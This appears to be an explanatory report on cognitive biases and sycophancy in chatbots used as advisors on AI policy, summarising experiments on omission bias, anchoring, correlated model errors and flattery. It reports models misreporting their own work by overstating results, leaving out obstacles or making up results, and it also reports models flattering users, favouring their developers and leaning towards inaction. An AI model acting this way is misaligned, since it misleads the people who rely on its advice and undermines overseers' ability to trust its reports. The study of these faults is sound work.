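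Developers then turn the model into a chatbot. People rate its answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. A rater who sees only one answer may reward it for sounding responsible, without knowing that the model would give the opposite answer if the question were reworded. Developers also choose which traits to encourage. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 towards honesty, warmth and curiosity, among other traits. Few people would object to these, but a model trained to be warm might describe a weak safety plan too kindly.

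Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: one trained only on text, one trained further as a chatbot, and one trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version strongly preferred inaction and leaned towards answering "no", according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Those two biases therefore seem to come from chatbot training rather than from the original text. The comparison covers one family of models, and it does not separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the developer's own choices.

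### A preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over equal or lesser harm from acting. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine because of a small risk of side effects, even though the disease is more dangerous.

Cheung and colleagues gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Dolan reports that the models were more likely to recommend the status quo when asked about legalising a controversial practice that would benefit public health, a type of case that resembles policy advice.

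The researchers also posed problems in which people could make a sacrifice to help others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the generous option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

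The models also showed a separate bias towards answering "no". The researchers took everyday disputes from an internet forum and asked either whether someone was wrong to do something or wrong not to do it. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for permission, and the model must say whether to give it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the model must say whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one case and die in the other, so its answers reflect a preference for inaction rather than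 a view about the deer.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | Under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, omission bias was 49 per cent in the small version of Llama 3.1 and 11 per cent in the large one. But Gemini 2.0 Flash had little omission bias and a considerable bias towards acting, whatever the result. The percentages overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which ethical theories disagree. In a random sample from the larger pool, the average rate for five models, including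 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, was 7.5 per cent, compared with 16.6 per cent on the selected dilemmas. None of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

### Advice on delaying a release

Omission bias favours whatever will happen if nobody acts, so it does not consistently favour caution about AI. It favours release if a company has already set a launch date, and delay if the model stays in the laboratory until reviewers approve it. The bias towards answering "no" depends on how the question is worded, so the two biases can reinforce or oppose each other.

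| What happens if nobody acts | Question to the chatbot | Omission bias favours | Bias towards "no" favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases the model | Should we delay the release? | Release | Release |
| The company releases the model | Should we let the release go ahead? | Release | Delay |
| The model stays unreleased | Should we approve the release? | Delay | Delay |
| The model stays unreleased | Should we keep holding it back? | Delay | Release |

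The experiments used moral dilemmas, not governance decisions, so the table is a prediction. If it is right, two companies with identical test results could receive opposite advice because one schedules its launches and the other requires approval for them. Similarly, a biased model would tend to advise against passing a new AI law, but also to advise letting an existing law lapse if parliament must renew it to keep it in force.

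Omission bias is common in people, so executives may have it too. An executive reluctant to change a launch schedule would then get advice from the chatbot that supports this reluctance, and could mistake it for an independent judgement. Asking the question both ways would expose a contradiction but not show which answer was right.

### Anchoring, framing and longer reasoning

Anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen, also affects models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 short management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had a plain version and one with an irrelevant feature added, such as a number. Kraishan sampled each version ten times and measured how far the average answer moved between versions, as a share of the whole scale. A positive score meant that the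 answer moved in the direction people's answers typically do.

All seven models showed anchoring, with an average score of 0.16, a shift of about 1.6 steps on a scale with eleven options. An official who mentions last year's estimate of 10 per cent before asking for a new one will probably pull the answer towards 10. It would be better to ask first and reveal the old figure afterwards. The result also complicates Finnveden's proposal that an advisor should counter people's anchors with a number from the other end of the range, because the same anchor may also bias the advisor.

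People tend to choose differently when the same outcomes are framed as gains ("200 saved") or as losses ("400 die"). The models also changed their answers, but in the opposite direction, with an average score of −0.34. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) also ran against the human pattern in every model, though five scenarios per bias were too few to establish this firmly. Kraishan concludes that a list of human biases is the wrong checklist for auditing a model. An auditor who tested only for the human framing effect would not find it, and would miss that the models' answers still depended on the wording.

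*CogBias* (2026) reports that earlier studies found framing effects in models similar to those in people, and sometimes stronger after chatbot training. Kraishan tested later models but also used a different method, so the reversal may not be a trend.

Many recent models can write out long reasoning before they answer, but in Kraishan's experiment, models that did so were no less biased than their counterparts, and anchoring persisted even at the greatest length observed. Telling models to restate the numbers in the question reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Asking for more reasoning made it substantially longer in only one of the models, so the experiment provides little evidence about the much longer reasoning that some models now use.

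The best evidence that some biases fade in later models comes from Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They separated errors of belief, such as misjudging a probability, from departures from consistent preferences, such as taking a sure gain but gambling to avoid an equivalent loss. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten belief questions correctly, and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. But later models showed more human bias in their preferences. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. The researchers suspect that more training data improved the models' beliefs, while human feedback made their preferences more human.

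Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and Kraishan's results suggest that models' preferences have not simply become more human since then. An official would probably get better help from a current chatbot in working out the probability of an accident than in deciding how much risk the public should accept.

A question that contains a false assumption can also mislead a model. *FramingQA* (2026) found that models gave inconsistent answers about the same facts in law, medicine, finance and robotics when the question changed. An official who asks why a reporting rule has slowed AI research may receive several plausible reasons even if research has not slowed. This differs from sycophancy because the official need not have expressed an opinion.

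Cheung and colleagues did not test whether their models' biases influenced users, but two other studies suggest that slanted answers can influence people. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that chatbot summaries of product reviews tend to be more positive than the originals, and that people were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading the summary. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes a study in which accurate chatbot answers about history modestly shifted readers' opinions, because the models framed the facts in ways that can carry over from their training text. Officials may weigh evidence more carefully than shoppers, but a minister who reads a summary instead of the consultation responses is in a similar position.

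### Names, developers and AI-written answers

In Marsh's test, the nuclear-power argument's rating fell from 0.78 to 0.58 when its source changed from the university institute to the anti-nuclear foundation. The mismatch between the argument and the foundation's usual position may not fully explain the drop, because the model also praised the institute's rigour. But other answers also suggest that such mismatches lower ratings. For example, a model marked down an argument for restraint in public spending because it came from Germany's Social Democrats, who usually favour public investment.

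An official who wants a chatbot to rate submissions on an AI bill can avoid this by removing the names first. But the source of a claim is sometimes relevant. For example, a developer's statement that its own model is safe deserves less trust than the same statement from an independent laboratory.

Removing names would not stop a model from favouring text like its own. If models preferred AI-written text, a submission a company drafted with a chatbot could score higher than one a small charity wrote without one. The closest evidence concerns answers to test questions rather than prose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used some models to mark the answers of others without an answer key. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, and overrated models from the same developer or family most. When a marker made the same mistake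 as the model it was marking, it counted the wrong answer as right. The researchers link this to earlier concerns that models rate their own output too highly.

The markers also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they rejected correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. AI companies often use a current model to help assess the next one. Unless people give the older model the right answers, it could underrate a successor that is more capable and perhaps more dangerous.

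Models may also favour their developers more directly. Anthropic has said that its models tended to view the company more positively than they viewed other leading developers, but it gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference is. Yet the company uses Claude to judge its own practices. In a footnote to the same report, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5 scored each of the company's training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for whether it might encourage a model to seek power. No environment scored above 18 out of 100, apart from a few for which the scoring failed to run. The low scores may well be right, but a single bias in the model could skew them all, as it could Claude's ratings of how much of the company's research AI performs.

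### Models' reports on their own work

A decision-maker who delegates research to a model usually reads only the report it writes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 per cent, but the models' write-ups overstated these results.

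In a similar study by Kirgis and colleagues, summarised in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers scored the agents' work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One cause was the agents' poor judgement of what a publishable result requires.

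Omissions are harder to notice than exaggeration. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two tests, its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding tool substantially reduced the problem. Anthropic found a more serious fault in Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes made up results when software tools failed during difficult tasks.

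These faults would be dangerous in a risk report. Suppose a model runs 40 safety tests, three of them crash, and the model writes in its summary that no test found a dangerous capability. That is true, but reviewers would believe that all 40 tests had produced a result. To find the problem, someone would have to compare the summary with the list of planned tests and the original records, because checking the summary's claims one by one would not reveal it.

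### When different models make the same mistake

Consulting several models helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the match rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models from different developers. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common.

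The overlap was greater still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead both people and models. Whatever the cause, a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the models share. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

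Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The number of effective votes depends on the number of models, *k*, and the average correlation between their errors, *r*:

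effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member.

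Agreement among the models still had some value. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9 per cent of them. On the rest, the majority was right about 63 per cent of the time. But nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer, while about one in eleven of the models' unanimous answers was wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the prompt style or the model family does not solve the problem. The ten models in that study provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones.

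Disagreement between models may be more useful than agreement. On 98.4 per cent of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the models gave the right answer, though the vote often failed to select it. An official who sees models disagree about a clause in an AI bill knows where to check the evidence, and should not settle the question by counting votes.

Kohli's figures for human judges were 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison probably favours people, because a human majority defined the right answers. The questions were also about the meaning of sentences, which is far from AI policy. Still, the results suggest that a ministry already using one chatbot would often learn more from a competent outside specialist than from a second chatbot, because chatbots tend to make many of the same errors.

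### Whether testing can remove a model's biases

Chatbots are easier to test than human advisors, so a developer or ministry might measure a model's bias and correct it before anyone relies on the advice. Measurement is cheap. Lee and colleagues spent about $25 on AI use to build their 218 pairs of questions. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models.

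The number of these measurements makes them look more stable than they are. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements, and they argue that earlier conclusions about those judgements do not hold. GPT-4o was among the models that Cheung and colleagues found biased towards inaction, yet it had the lowest rate in the tests by Lee and colleagues. A model's low score on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of how biased it would be on a different question from an official.

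Correction is harder than measurement. Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt on eight models, with these average results:

| Instruction to the model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
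| Argue against your first answer | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Imagine that the default were reversed | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Step-by-step thinking cut omission bias by 16 percentage points, but a rise in the opposite bias offset half of that improvement. The last two instructions made omission bias worse. One of these, imagining a reversed default, closely resembles a technique Finnveden wants advisors to use on people who resist change, so a method that sounds sensible for people may backfire when a model applies it to itself. Results also varied between models. Stating a principle first reduced omission bias on average but raised it from 49 to 90 per cent in the smallest Llama model.

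Bini and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a rational investor made its answers only modestly more rational, and adding useful information to that instruction did not work. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* warns that a bias removed in one context often returns in another. Developers can also change the training, which may work better, since the text-only version of Llama did not show the omission bias of the chatbot version. Officials cannot change the training themselves, so they depend on the developer, which may update the model and make earlier test results out of date.

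Favouritism towards a developer can also be measured if the test keeps the facts the same. A ministry could describe one safety record, attribute it to Anthropic in half the prompts and to a rival in the other half, and compare the ratings. Asking the model which company is safer would not test this, because the companies' records differ and there is no agreed correct answer. Dentella and colleagues add that a model with less cognitive bias is not necessarily a better decision-maker. It could give the same wrong answer to every version of a question.

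Testing therefore protects a ministry most when it uses a fixed prompt for a narrow, repeated task, such as sorting thousands of consultation responses with the names removed. Staff can try that exact prompt on cases they have already judged, measure the errors, and repeat the test after each update. Testing offers much less protection to a minister who regularly asks new questions and words them differently each time.

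## Whether agreeable advice changes decisions

People often reveal which answer they want by how they word a question. In the test by Marsh and a colleague, such hints in two emails led a model to give opposite verdicts on AI regulation, even though a single prompt asked for both replies.

Sycophancy may not be the whole explanation. The prompt said both offices wanted help sharpening their testimony for a parliamentary hearing, and it told the model to be "maximally helpful" to each recipient. A model could take that as a request to argue each office's case. The emails also raised different issues, so the model had different evidence to weigh. In some other versions of this small test, the model pointed out that the prompt asked it to support a particular view. No official received the replies, so the test does not show whether agreeable advice changes people's decisions.

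### How training on approval produces agreement

When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, they usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to give more of the answers that the reward model scores highly.

Training can make a chatbot flatter users even if nobody intends to reward flattery. If raters choose agreeable answers slightly more often than critical ones of the same quality, the reward model learns that agreement predicts approval, and training makes agreement more common. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a mistaken user in 40 out of 100 answers before this training. If training doubles the odds of an agreeable answer, from 40:60 to 80:60, the chatbot agrees 57 per cent of the time. If training quadruples the odds, it agrees 73 per cent of the time. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and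 colleagues, 2026) cites a formal demonstration by Shapira and colleagues that training on human feedback amplifies sycophancy when answers that endorse the user's beliefs tend to earn high rewards.

Sycophancy also has causes other than approval ratings. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Google's PaLM models were more sycophantic at larger sizes and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and suitable responses. The models also agreed with users about false sums that they could otherwise identify as wrong.

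Developers also have a commercial reason to keep some sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the affirming one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. But too much sycophancy can hurt the developer, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a test of 106 models, cites this episode along with a training reward designed to discourage sycophancy.

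### An experiment on personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of people's actions. On average, the models explicitly endorsed the user's actions or plans 49 per cent more often than people did.

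Some of the requests were posts from an internet forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts with that verdict. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of potentially harmful actions, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

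The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. Those who talked to the approving chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent of those who received approving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who received disapproving advice.

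Participants often described the approving chatbots as "objective" or "fair". They rated the approving answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Neither a warmer tone nor labelling the reply as AI-written significantly changed how people judged the conflict. If the same is true in government, labelling a flattering memo as AI-written would not protect a minister from being swayed by it.

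### An experiment with a group that had no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions people made with and without a chatbot. Their 1,510 American participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, or rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or went straight to the decision. Each participant made some decisions in each of these three ways.

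The ordinary chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was sycophantic. About 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it moved people away from that leaning. Without a chatbot, the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a measure of how widely choices vary). The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved roughly the same distance.

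Few of the experts surveyed expected this result. Of 249 in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey may have exaggerated the experts' pessimism by asking them about sycophancy just before they made their predictions.

There was at least weak statistical evidence of convergence in ten of the tasks and of divergence in only one, which asked how much participants would pay for coffee. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, 77 per cent of its considerations supported the participant. The convergence almost disappeared, and with it most of the benefit of the advice, but participants' choices were no further apart than without a chatbot.

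Officials who all consult one chatbot could converge on its mistake, so convergence is not always an improvement. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved participants' accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so they seem to have learned something true from it. Most tasks had no correct answer, and participants became more confident about those too. If officials came to agree more on how much AI risk the public should accept, the chatbot might have moved them all towards the level its answers favoured.

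### Why both results can hold

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their experiments cannot show how either would compare with no advice. They left out a neutral chatbot partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues did include one, and the effects on judgement largely disappeared:

| Experiment | Agreeable advice compared with | Effect of the agreeable advice |
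|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving advice | People felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot | No significant change in certainty, or in blame towards the other person |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | People with opposite leanings made more similar choices |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people in a dispute rate how right they were at 5 out of 7 before taking advice. Disapproving advice lowers the rating to 3.5, and agreeable advice that mentions a few points on the other side lowers it to 4.8. People who get agreeable advice end up 1.3 points more convinced they were right than those who get disapproving advice, but slightly less convinced than they were at the start. Both findings could therefore be true, even of the same people.

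The chatbots also had different information. In a personal conflict, a chatbot gets only the user's side and has few facts to add. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot received a description of the task and could often contribute a calculation or an argument the participant had overlooked. An official who pastes in the full text of a draft law gives a chatbot similar material. An executive who complains to a chatbot that outside critics have been unfair about a safety plan is more like Cheng's participants. The executive has a reputation to defend and gives the chatbot only one side of the story.

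Agreeable advice can affect behaviour even when it leaves beliefs unchanged. In a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who talked to a neutral one, though they were no more certain of their views. An official who already leaned towards a plan might go ahead with it sooner without being any surer that it was right.

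### How much an endorsement should count

Suppose a chatbot endorses 95 per cent of good plans and 60 per cent of bad ones, and half of all plans are good. Out of 1,000 plans, it endorses 475 good ones and 300 bad ones. Its endorsement should therefore raise an official's confidence that a plan is good from 50 to 61 per cent (475 ÷ 775). An official who thinks the chatbot endorses only 20 per cent of bad plans expects it to endorse 100 bad ones, and so becomes 83 per cent confident (475 ÷ 575).

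This difference can change a decision. An executive who wants to be 80 per cent sure before releasing a model would go ahead at 83 per cent but ask for more tests at 61 per cent. The chatbot's criticism is much stronger evidence than its praise. The chatbot criticises 25 good plans and 200 bad ones, so a plan it criticises has only an 11 per cent chance of being good.

The same figures can make two people agree more or less. Suppose that one official thinks a plan is 70 per cent likely to be good, while another puts it at 30 per cent. The chatbot agrees with an official's leaning 95 per cent of the time when the leaning is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If the plan is in fact good, their confidence in it will on average be:

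| | Official in favour | Official against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| After advice, if both know how often the chatbot wrongly agrees | 76% | 44% | 32 points |
| After advice, if both think it wrongly agrees only 20% of the time | 88% | 40% | 48 points |

When the officials know how sycophantic the chatbot is, they give little weight to its agreement and a lot to its disagreement. The chatbot mostly disagrees with the official who is mistaken. When they underestimate its sycophancy, each official treats routine agreement as strong support for their own view, and their views diverge.

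Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that their result arises because people who are used to chatbots expect them to be sycophantic and correct for it. In their data, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. This fits the explanation, but frequent users may also differ from others in ways unrelated to detecting flattery.

In the theoretical model that accompanies the experiment, the amount of sycophancy does not affect how far apart people end up, as long as they expect it. This would hold if users could subtract the slant, as they can with scales that always read two kilograms too high. A bare yes or no is harder to correct. If a chatbot endorsed 95 per cent of good plans and 95 per cent of bad ones, an official who knew this would learn nothing from an endorsement.

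### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

Chatbots usually give reasons along with a verdict, and they can choose reasons that suit the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes someone who tells a chatbot a hypothesis and gets back examples that fit it, instead of examples drawn at random from the world. A person who mistakes these examples for a random sample counts each one as confirmation, even though the chatbot would have supplied the same kind of examples if the hypothesis had been false.

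The effect on many such people follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let *h* be a hypothesis, *d*₀ a person's original evidence and *d*₁ the chatbot's example. If people pick the hypothesis they mention in proportion to how probable they think it is, then

average of p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = p(*h* | *d*₀)

People's average belief in each hypothesis is the same after the conversation as before, so as a group they get no closer to the truth. But each person is likely to become more certain of whichever hypothesis they mentioned.

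Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed participants further sequences. A sequence such as 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it doesn't help people choose between them, whereas 2-8-14 rules out the wrong one.

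| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Had instructions to be agreeable, but none on choosing sequences | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Had no instructions on choosing sequences or being agreeable | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot also raised participants' confidence about as much as the one that deliberately confirmed their guesses. Flattery does not seem to explain its poor result, since people did no worse with the chatbot instructed to flatter them. The choice of examples probably mattered more. No group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether people did worse with the ordinary chatbot than they would have with none.

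A similar problem could arise in safety testing. A reviewer who believes that a model gives dangerous answers only to long prompts might ask a chatbot for examples and receive ten long prompts that produced such answers. Every example would be genuine, but a random sample of dangerous answers might show that short prompts produce them too. The reviewer would do better to ask for a random sample or for cases that do not fit the theory.

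*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer conversations. In each of 100 rounds, a user states an opinion and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. It either reports one at random or gives the response that best supports the opinion, which it can make up in some versions. The user updates perfectly by Bayes' rule. The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of something false.

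This rarely happened when the chatbot always chose at random. It happened significantly more often when the chatbot favoured the user's opinion in just a tenth of rounds, even if it could report only true evidence. Checking each statement for accuracy would therefore not have solved the problem.

The researchers then simulated users who suspected sycophancy and estimated its extent from the chatbot's answers. These users went wrong much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. They were better at detecting a chatbot that nearly always flattered them than one that did so occasionally. A chatbot that selected which facts to present misled them more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

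These simulations help reconcile the pessimistic theory with Conlon and Schwardmann's encouraging result. People who correct for sycophancy can do well on average while a few still become certain of something false. A good average is less reassuring when a single executive makes the decision. But the simulated users got information only from the chatbot, whereas officials usually have colleagues and opponents who supply facts it left out.

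### Advice that usually turns out well

Leaders cannot always identify a flatterer by watching how the advice turns out. Robert Axelrod and Scott Page, game theorists at the University of Michigan, explain why in *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (2026). In the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they define a rational sycophant as an advisor who supports an action despite expecting it to be harmful, even though the leader's rewards for good advice are as large as the punishments for bad advice.

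An advisor can gain by recommending an action that usually goes well but whose rare failures are so bad that it does more harm than good on average. Suppose that releasing a model brings $1 billion in benefits in 98 cases out of 100 and causes $200 billion of damage in each of the other two. The expected result is (0.98 × $1 billion) − (0.02 × $200 billion), a loss of about $3 billion. But an advisor who receives a bonus if the release goes well and pays an equal penalty if it goes badly has a 98 per cent chance of gaining by recommending it.

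The leader learns slowly from experience how risky such releases are. Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that they are completely safe or that each carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster. The probability that they are the risky kind is still 45 per cent after ten releases without a disaster, and 27 per cent after 50. Meanwhile, the advisor who recommended all of them has a perfect record and probably more influence.

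The public forecasting record that Shulman and Finnveden want AI advisors to build would also be slow to expose this error. An advisor that puts the risk at zero would have an average Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one that correctly puts it at 2 per cent.

Axelrod and Page studied human advisors. A chatbot has no career to advance, but training one on whether users were later pleased with its advice could produce the same behaviour, because users would be pleased with 98 releases out of 100. The Ford School's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026) reports that the researchers apply their model to several failures, including the Challenger space shuttle disaster and General Motors' decision to keep a flawed ignition switch. They recommend that leaders judge advisors by the depth and coherence of their reasoning instead of by outcomes, and adopt formal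 procedures that consider the worst case. An AI company could follow this advice by having its chatbot describe the worst plausible result of a release and estimate its probability, and only then asking for a recommendation.

### How sycophantic current models are

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. For each of the 30 tasks, they sent one message for each leaning. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Just under three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024. More reasoning before the answer made little difference in the three models they tested at different settings.

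Other measures are more favourable. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The company reported sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o.

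These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers measured different things. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under pressure, spoke frankly and gave only deserved praise. A low score for flattery doesn't show that a chatbot's briefings are balanced, because it could pass all of these checks and still give a minister four arguments for a bill and two against it, then give the opposition two for and four against.

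It is also unclear whether competition will reduce sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the approving chatbot to the disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. People may like about as much agreement as current chatbots give them, which would give developers little commercial reason to increase or reduce it.

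### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most practical remedy so far is to ask a question instead of stating an opinion. Dubois and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects and turned each into ten statements with the same content. They gave all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two models score the answers for sycophancy, which included flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. The questions produced almost none, while the statements produced much more, especially when the user expressed certainty ("I am convinced that…") or wrote in the first person.

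The researchers then tried to reduce the sycophancy that statements produced. Lower numbers in the table, which are on the scale of their statistical model, mean less sycophancy.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Tell the model to turn the statement into a question, then answer it | 0.16 |
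| Have a separate model turn the statement into a question first | −0.55 |

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little, and less than simply telling the model not to be sycophantic.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the study for general readers, notes that the tests used single messages written by a model, on subjects with no clear correct answer. The tests covered hobbies, relationships and health but not public policy. Questions may also have scored well partly because they gave the model no opinion to agree with, so the scores do not prove that its answers were accurate.

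An official can still apply the result easily by asking "Should the company delay this release?" instead of writing "I think the company must delay this release". But asking a question is not enough if the message has already described the sender's worries, as both emails in Marsh's test did before asking what the evidence most strongly supported. The official would also have to remove those worries and the minister's name. A separate model could do this automatically, though it might also delete information needed for the answer, such as which rules the minister has the power to change.

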